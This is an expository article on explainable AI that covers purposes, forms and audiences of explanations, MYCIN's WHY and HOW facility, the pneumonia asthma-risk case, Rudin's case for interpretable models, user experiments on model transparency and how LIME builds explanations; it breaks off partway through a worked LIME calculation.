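# How explanations of AI systems differ: purpose, form, audience, relation to the model and level of abstraction

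## What an explanation of an AI system is, and five ways in which explanations differ

An explanation of an AI system is information about why or how the system produces its outputs, put in terms that a particular person can use. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that works on such explanations. It exists because the most capable AI systems are trained in a way that leaves even their makers unsure how they work, while the people who build, use and are accountable for these systems still want to know the reasons for their outputs.

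Two explanations of the same system can both be correct and have almost nothing in common. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The people involved need different explanations, and each would have little use for the others'. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know the purpose of the swerve, which was to save a life. A court wants the rule behind the decision, so that it can settle who is responsible for the damage.

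### What there is to explain

Most current AI systems are trained models. A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a patient's test results or a photograph, and computes an output, such as a risk score or a label. Each item of information in the input (an age, a word, a patch of an image) is an input feature. The output also depends on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one quantity in the calculation affects the next. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It runs the model on many examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

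A neural network, the usual kind of model for images and text, computes its output through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result, which the unit passes on, is called its activation. With this function, if a unit receives 2 and 3 and its weights are 0.5 and −1, the total is −2 and the activation is 0. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the input.

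A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It writes an answer one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text and running again. Many language models also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, before the answer. This reads like an explanation whether or not it matches the computation behind the answer. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that such models learn their own strategies during training. It says these strategies are contained in the billions of computations behind every word and start out "inscrutable" to the developers.

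The owner of such a network can read every weight and record every activation. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) note that any program on an ordinary computer could "explain" itself by dumping the contents of memory after each instruction, and that a neural network could do the same by printing all its weights and activations. They conclude that for anything but a trivial problem, the printout would be neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. A person could easily follow each multiplication and still not know, after following all of them, whether the model had relied on the patient's age or on the name of the hospital.

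The common complaint that AI is a "black box" covers two problems. Outsiders often have no access to a model's weights, and even insiders who have access often cannot make sense of them. Publishing the weights would solve only the first problem. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, argues more generally that whether a recipient understands a system is an empirical question, which making information about the model visible does not settle.

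### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation is about one output, such as the score of one patient. A global explanation is about the model's behaviour as a whole. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a case that needed both. An image classifier had done very well in the PASCAL VOC competition. Researchers made heat maps, which colour each part of a photograph by how much it counted towards the label. Each map was a local explanation. For a global explanation, they sorted the maps for photographs of horses into groups and found that the classifier had four distinct strategies. One was to detect a horse and rider. Another relied on wooden hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, relied on a copyright tag that many of the horse pictures carried.

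An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces the reader, whether or not it is true. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Gilpin and colleagues mention heat maps of cancer images that highlight the hospital's name. A radiologist would find that an absurd reason for a diagnosis, but the model may have used exactly that. If so, the map correctly shows a fault in the model, and a reader who rejected the map as implausible would miss that fault.

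The opposite mistake, accepting a poor explanation, is probably more common. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people accept "placebic" information, which is phrased as a reason but has no content. A reader's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good. Sheh and Monteath add that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced those decisions. The reader may be unable to tell whether the explanation shown is that one.

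Sheh and Monteath accept that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a service robot surprises its user, they would accept the explanation the user is most likely to understand, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour wherever the user is likely to see it. For an accident investigation, they would accept only the true reason.

### The five dimensions

| Dimension | Question it answers | Usual values |
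|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What does someone want the explanation for? | Debugging, deciding whether to trust, validation, insight into data, contesting a decision |
| Form | How does it appear on the page or screen? | Numbers, curves, a heat map, rules, examples, a diagram, sentences |
| Audience | Who has to use it, knowing what, and able to do what? | Developers, experts in the field of use, people whom a decision affects, regulators |
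| Relation to the model | Where does it come from? | Built into the model, or extracted from it |
| Level of abstraction | In what terms does it describe the system? | Single weights, internal parts, human concepts, the task |

People leave purpose unstated more often than any other dimension, partly because one heat map can serve several purposes. In debugging, a developer has found a fault and wants to know its cause in order to change the model or its training data. Other users need to decide whether to trust a system, such as a doctor who must either act on a patient's risk score or ignore it. Validation means checking a system against a standard before people depend on it, often when nothing seems to be wrong. The horse classifier passed its tests, and according to Samek and Müller neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed the copyright tags for many years. When the purpose is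 insight into data, the model is only an instrument. A biologist who trains a model to link genes with a disease may care much more about which genes it relied on than about its predictions.

These four are the standard purposes, though the lists vary. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, lists the purposes as justifying, controlling, improving and discovering, and includes debugging under control. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021) treats validation and debugging as separate situations in which someone might want an explanation. A person affected by a decision may also want an explanation in order to contest it. A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change, is often useful to that person.

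*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reported that explanations had yet to be used successfully for debugging. The horse classifier is only a partial counterexample, because the heat maps exposed a fault but debugging also requires repairing it. The same text lists "gaining trust" as a goal and gives the example of a doctor who can finally trust a model to diagnose cancer. That is a riskier aim than helping the doctor decide, because an explanation can raise the doctor's confidence in a bad model and so undermine the decision. Gilpin and colleagues warn of systems that people trust but that do not deserve it.

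Form is easier to see and easier to overrate, because the same content can take many forms. An attribution, for example, is a score for how much each input feature contributed to an output. A designer can print the scores as a column of numbers, draw them as bars, colour them onto the image or write them out as a sentence without changing the content. Form is therefore distinct from level of abstraction, although readers tend to assume that words are high-level and numbers low-level. For example, "The fourth weight of the third unit is 0.2" is a plain English sentence at the lowest level of abstraction, while a single number can measure how much a human concept such as "striped" mattered to a classification.

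Audience covers what people know, their role and what they can do with the explanation. Samek and Müller imagine an AI system that analyses patient data. The patient might learn from it that their blood sugar is too high, and the doctor might learn of an unusual relation between several blood values. The hospital, or a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration, would care less about any one patient than about the patterns the model had learned from all of them.

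An explanation's audience is separate from its purpose. The same developer may debug a model one week and validate it the next, and will need different evidence for each task. A doctor and a regulator may both be deciding whether to trust the same model and still need different vocabularies. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) comes close to merging audience with purpose by describing two camps: "RED XAI", for researchers and developers who want to understand and improve systems, and "BLUE XAI", which is meant to build trust and accountability for end users.

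Explanations also differ in their relation to the model. A built-in explanation (also called intrinsic or ante-hoc) is one that a person reads directly off a model simple enough to read. The usual example, which *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) also uses, is a small decision tree, a short branching series of questions that ends in an answer. An extracted explanation (also called post hoc) comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. Some of these procedures require access to the model's internals. Others, as *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) notes, require only submitting inputs and observing the outputs.

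One way to extract an explanation is to build a surrogate, a simple model that people can read, fitted to imitate the complicated one either everywhere or near one input. The surrogate may behave differently from the original, and Sheh and Monteath point out that in general the only way to find out where is to keep probing. A built-in explanation has no such gap, but a decision tree, for example, is readable only if it is small. Sheh and Monteath treat the distinction between extracted and built-in explanations as a continuum. They place methods that examine the inside of a neural network somewhere in the middle, because these may recover some of what the network used but can't guarantee an accurate account of how it operated.

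An explanation's level of abstraction depends on the terms it uses to describe the system. The lowest level describes single weights and activations. The next describes internal parts, including internal features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that respond to something recognisable, such as a wheel. A higher level uses the concepts that people in the field use, and the highest describes the task that the system is solving. The best-known scheme of this kind is the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Higher-level explanations leave out more detail, which is a loss only if the reader needs it.

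### Where these distinctions come from

Samek and Müller separated three facets of an explanation: its recipient, its information content and its role. Recipient is audience. Role is mostly purpose, though they divide it into the question that a method answers ("why is this image classified as car and not as truck") and the use people want to make of the answer. Information content includes explanations of what the model's internal parts represent, of individual predictions and of overall behaviour, as well as explanations by representative training examples. The first of these is a level of abstraction, the second and third are local and global, and the last is a form. Separating form from level gives two dimensions in place of one. None of the three facets covers whether a model was readable to begin with, though Samek and Müller remark elsewhere that linear models are interpretable by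 nature.

Three years later, Gilpin and colleagues argued that the word "explanation" is ambiguous until someone specifies its use and audience. They call it a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word that people pack with different meanings. Their third factor, capabilities, is what the system constructing the explanation has access to, which is close to relation to the model. Many other authors treat local versus global as a separate dimension, which *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) both call scope.

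### MYCIN: a faithful explanation that did not teach

All five dimensions were already present in MYCIN, a Stanford University program from the 1970s that advised physicians on diagnosing and treating bacterial infections. MYCIN was an expert system with no trained weights. Its builders interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, which eventually numbered about 450. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish the organism's identity. Any unresolved condition in those rules became a new goal, which the program pursued in the same way. When it needed information that only the physician could supply, it printed a question.

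When the system asked a question, the physician could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed rule 37 in English, with its conditions sorted into settled and open. The settled conditions were that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. The open one was whether the infection had begun outside hospital. If it had, there was "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8, where 1 means certainty) that the organism belonged to a group called the Enterobacteriaceae.

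If the physician typed WHY a second time, the program moved up one step in its reasoning and cited rule 3, which needed the organism's group to determine its identity. HOW traced the reasoning in the opposite direction. When the physician typed HOW about oxygen, the program cited rule 27, which had given 0.8 to this answer and 0.2 to the alternative. When the physician typed HOW about the stain, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

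These explanations were built into the program and were about as faithful as an explanation can be. During a consultation, the program recorded in a tree each goal, each rule it tried for that goal and whether the rule succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. The rules used a library of only 60 basic components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule it had applied into English.

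WHY began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the team agreed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. The purpose then changed from debugging to helping the user decide whether to trust the program, the audience from programmers to physicians, and the form from code to sentences. The source of the explanation did not change, nor did its level, which was still that of single rules and goals. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, they rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

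Then William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, tried to use the same rules for teaching. His program GUIDON, which he describes in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, gave a medical student a case to solve and compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. The plan depended on the experts' rules making sense to students.

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, calls one test session pivotal. The student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, yet MYCIN had a rule that linked ages between 15 and 55 with that organism. Some of the rule's other conditions were still open, so MYCIN had not yet concluded anything, and nothing in the rule marked age as the condition that mattered medically. In a different rule, about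 alcoholic patients over 17, the age condition looked the same in print but was there only to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic.

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey sorts what MYCIN lacked into support, strategy and structure. Support is the reason a rule is true. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained neither fact. A doctor who knows the reason knows when to break the rule, since an infection that may kill the child matters more than blackened teeth.

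Strategy is the plan behind the order of the steps. In one consultation, MYCIN's questions covered neurosurgery, crowded housing, alcohol and hospital infection, in that order. Often one question came before another because somebody had entered its rule earlier, so a student could not learn diagnosis from the sequence. Structure is how the concepts are related, and MYCIN's knowledge base had basic gaps. For example, it did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

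A more detailed trace would not have helped, because the missing knowledge was not in the program to be traced. It was not always on the tip of the experts' tongues either. When Clancey and colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they followed every day, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. Supplying the knowledge meant rebuilding the system as a new one, NEOMYCIN, after many hours with the original authors of the rules. (Clancey's case rests on a close reading of the rules and on sessions like the one about *Neisseria*. It does not rest on a measured comparison of how much students learned.)

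Students did not need finer detail either. Clancey observes that an explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds unless someone cuts it short. Another rule linked a low white blood cell count to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. An explanation at a higher level of abstraction makes this rule intelligible: when a patient's defences are down, organisms that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

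The physicians whom the team first had in mind already knew most of this, so a printed rule could work as a reminder for them. It could not do so for students, who had yet to learn the material. Looking back, Clancey (1993) wrote in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the community that uses it, and is not an inherent property of the system.

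## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read

In the 1990s Bruce Buchanan, who had co-edited the book on MYCIN, worked on another medical project, which used models trained on patient records instead of hand-written rules. The project aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight statistical and machine-learning methods for predicting whether a patient would die, based on what doctors found when the patient first arrived. The researchers built each model from the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others.

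The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and the researchers decided that these were too risky to use on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain the decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, and describe a newer kind of model that might have spared the project the choice. (Rich Caruana had been a member of the original team.)

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

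Another method in the project learned if-then rules from the records. The rules were less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read them. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors would expect the reverse, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The rule nevertheless matched the records. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients who had asthma and sent them directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule therefore described the risk of death for asthma patients who got intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if that patient goes home. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the treatment that had made the risk low.

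Testing the models on more patients from the same records could not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so a model that rated asthma as protective predicted their survival more accurately. Someone who knew enough medicine to recognize the problem had to look at what the model had learned.

Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried about the patterns they had not found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned from this that pregnancy lowers the risk.

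The researchers chose logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each input feature a single weight and adds up the weighted values. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

This choice made the predictions less accurate. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's two datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the other, the gap was about 0.02. Doctors who rely on a model that ranks patients badly will also send some of the wrong people home. A later paper from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community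 acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), concluded that it was important to seek the highest possible predictive performance.

### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues went back to the dataset with the smaller gap. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and has 46 input features, such as age, temperature, laboratory results and findings from a chest X-ray. They fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

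$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so its expected value $E[y]$ is the probability of death. The function $g$ turns a probability $p$ into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, a scale on which contributions can be added. The constant $\beta_0$ is the baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that gives the contribution, positive or negative, of one feature's value, and each $f_{ij}$ gives the contribution of a combination of two. Logistic regression is the special case with no pair terms and a straight line for every $f_j$.

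The model adds up a patient's points and converts the total to a risk with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{total}})$. The baseline is about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point. For an 86-year-old whose fever adds exactly 1 and whose other points sum to zero, the total is −0.85 and the risk is about 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age contributes −0.27 and the risk is about 19%.

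The training procedure learns the shape of each curve from the data. It starts with flat curves, compares the predicted risks with the patients' actual outcomes, and fits a very small decision tree, which uses only one feature, to the errors. A tree for age might split the patients at 67 and raise the score slightly for everyone older. The procedure adds a fraction of this correction to the age curve, moves on to another feature, and cycles through the features many times, so each curve becomes the sum of many small steps. Caruana and colleagues ran the procedure on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. They used the spread among the 100 versions to calculate error bars for each curve.

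After fitting the single-feature curves, the procedure ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much they would reduce the remaining errors. It kept ten pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms. One pair combines age with cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, would be a poor way to compare such models, because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 89% of the time without identifying any patient at risk of dying. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had already pointed out, in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule-based decision support models*, that the most accurate classifier may not detect enough of the patients it is meant to find. Caruana and colleagues reported the following AUC scores for this task and a second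 one, predicting which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days.

| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees, added in sequence) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

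These gaps are small and each column comes from a single test set, so the exact ranking is weak evidence of which model is most accurate. A safer conclusion is that making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The comparison did not include a neural network, but one that beat logistic regression by 0.02, as in the 1990s, would have scored about 0.86, roughly the same as the additive model. Much of the additive model's gain over logistic regression came from its curves. Logistic regression had to use age ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as 64–68 and 69–72. When the additive model had to use the experts' ranges for age and the other measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

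### Reading a curve and correcting it

A doctor can read each curve as an ordinary graph, with the feature along the bottom and the number of points as the height. Anything above zero raises the predicted risk. The age curve is flat until 50, rises slowly until 66, jumps slightly at 67, crosses zero at about 70 and then climbs quickly until the late eighties. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the jump by changing people's activity or health insurance, and so how soon they sought treatment.

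The heart rate curve looked odd for another reason. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The curve made this quirk of the records visible, which a table of accuracies would not have done.

The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. A doctor can change this by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma adds points. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction. But without the asthma term, the model treats asthma as making no difference, which is also wrong. Medical judgement has to determine how many points asthma should add, because too few asthma patients in the records went without intensive care to estimate it.

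Two more curves looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. The reason may be that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognised either problem. Caruana and colleagues recommended investigating both terms and probably removing or editing them.

Readers noticed all these faults because they contradicted something the readers already knew. They would probably have accepted a curve that was wrong but medically plausible. Caruana and colleagues also read the curves themselves and did not test whether practising doctors would find the same faults.

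Whether people can read such a model also depends on its size. The readmission model, trained on 195,901 patients, has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody is going to inspect that many graphs. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to the risk. One patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, and the top six terms were mostly counts of such visits. This is a faithful local explanation, but inspecting six terms out of thousands can't validate the model the way inspecting all 56 terms did for the pneumonia model.

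### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models that are readable to begin with for high-stakes decisions. She objects to extracting explanations from models that nobody can read. An explanation that matched such a model perfectly could replace it, and a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

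Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear imitation can't fit a curved relationship with age, and may compensate by using race, which is correlated with age and criminal record, even if COMPAS itself does not depend on race.

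Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it. COMPAS also requires more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data whose features are already meaningful, such as ages and test results. This matters because a hospital would not be persuaded to use a readable model if it were much less accurate. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

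Opinion remains divided. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* agrees that the trade-off is not fundamental, but states that models with built-in explanations typically lose a significant amount of performance. Some of the disagreement is about whether to compare methods only on a fixed dataset, which leaves out any gains from correcting the data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different methods applied to the same fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came afterwards, when engineers read the simple models, found mistakes in the data and helped to correct them.

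### Many good models for the same data

Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set to explain why accurate, readable models should exist. A Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. If $L(f)$ is the error of a model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, the set consists of all $f$ with $L(f) \leq L(f^*) + \varepsilon$. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The five methods in the pneumonia column above work in different ways, and their scores lie within 0.015 of one another. Rudin argues that when a Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models.

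In 2018 this argument rested mainly on plausibility. In an August 2026 interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin said that she and her collaborators had since proved that simple models perform as well as complex ones under very general conditions, provided that the data are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a talk by Rudin, explains that when data are noisy, complex models generalise poorly and a larger share of the simple models perform well.

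This supports readable models but limits what anyone can learn about the world from one of them, because a feature may be important in one good model and unimportant in another. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* shows a similar problem with extracted explanations. Several kinds of model trained on 10,000 simulated credit scores all had low error, but their attributions differed and sometimes ranked the features in a different order. Rudin's group now tries to compute whole Rashomon sets to find which features matter in every good model. Someone who wants to learn about the data needs that more than a faithful account of one model.

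### Where the argument is weaker

Interpretable models are harder to build for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training images. The network calculates the label from these similarities, so the explanation is part of the model. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. But the measure of similarity is also learned, so a reader can see which head the network matched but not why the two heads count as similar.

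Rudin's side has better evidence from medical images. According to INFORMS, her team studied a black-box model that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They then built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, a Duke thesis, describes this model and a way to produce many accurate prototype networks at once, so that users can remove faulty reasoning without losing accuracy. Rudin's theory predicts that simple models will succeed on noisy outcomes such as future cancer, but it gives little reason to expect one for tasks with hardly any noise, such as recognizing whether a photograph contains a horse.

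Rudin told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable" because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can check the result. For example, a doctor can see whether a program has outlined an organ correctly on a scan, and can fix the outline by hand.

Correlated inputs can make even the models that Rudin recommends misleading. Asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate features in the pneumonia data, but they presumably often occur together. Training can therefore divide their joint effect among the three terms in different ways without changing the predictions much. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the curves of correlated features. Removing asthma from the data might therefore just move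 its false benefit to wheezing. Editing the asthma curve after training avoids this, but leaves in place any part of the effect already assigned to wheezing. Each curve shows exactly what the model adds for a feature, but may be a poor guide to how that feature affects patients.

Readable models also take more work to build. To find a good set of rules, an algorithm has to minimise the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, another rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule sets is enormous, and Rudin concedes that such problems are hard, although newer algorithms solve some of them in minutes. Experts must also decide what counts as readable in their field, and many organisations have nobody trained to build such a model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin's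 group, lists ten technical challenges, several of which concern rules, scoring systems and additive models.

She replies that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a hospital or court. She doubts that companies will agree, because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a law banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

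### Whether readers notice mistakes

The case for readable models assumes that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four randomised experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). The 3,800 participants, recruited online, estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model.

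In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the screen either showed or hid the weights. The fifth group had no model. For ordinary apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions, so the four groups with a model differed only in what they could see of it.

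Each participant who was given a model considered twelve apartments. For each one, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model priced them far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, although following it would have improved their estimates. When the apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). For the less extreme apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly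 in how far they departed from the model's prediction.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. This suggested that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. The researchers tested this by warning half of another 800 people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they hadn't seen the warning, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who had.

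Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers might flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and hide a model's workings until someone asks for them. Their participants were members of the public using one simple kind of model, and doctors reading curves about their own patients might do better. The kind of explanation may matter too. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports on a technique that explains a self-driving car's behaviour in familiar concepts, at a higher level of abstraction than weights. The technique helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations.

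The apartment experiments tested people who were using a model to decide one case at a time. Caruana and colleagues instead wanted to inspect the whole model before anyone relied on it, and the experiments offer some evidence that a readable model helps with this. To find apartments that their model would misprice, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at its weights, saw how much it added for each bathroom, and made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They note that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

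## A husky taken for a wolf: explaining an image classifier from outside

An image classifier receives the colours of thousands of pixels, which nobody can read the way doctors read the inputs of the pneumonia model. People who must decide whether to trust such a classifier therefore usually rely on an extracted explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best-known extraction methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME works on any model (hence "model-agnostic") because it only submits inputs and records outputs.

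Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. A LIME explanation is local, so it mainly helps people judge a single prediction. To help people judge a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues show them a few explanations, chosen to cover as many of the important features as possible without repetition.

### How LIME builds an explanation

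Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog in the snow a 0.9 probability of being a wolf. LIME divides the photograph into patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the classifier's probability of "wolf" for each copy. LIME then fits a surrogate to these results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The surrogate gives each patch a score and predicts the probability of "wolf" by adding up the scores of the visible patches. The patches with the highest scores are the explanation.

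Formally, the explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $G$ is the set of surrogates that LIME may choose from. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a surrogate $g$ imitates the classifier near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error for $\mathcal{L}$:

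$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in it. $D$ is the copy's distance from the original, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight $\pi_x$ falls with distance. $\Omega$ is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ patches and infinite otherwise, which strictly limits the surrogate to $K$ patches.

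A toy calculation can use a photograph with only three patches: the dog's face, its body and the snow. Each patch hidden in a copy halves that copy's weight.

| Visible patches | Probability of "wolf" | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Face, body, snow | 0.9 | 1 |
| Face, snow | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| Body, snow | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| Face, body | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 0.8 | 1/4 |
| Face | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| Body | 0.1 | 1/4 |

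(The copy with everything hidden makes no difference, because the surrogate predicts zero for it whatever the scores are.) Minimising the weighted error gives one equation per patch:

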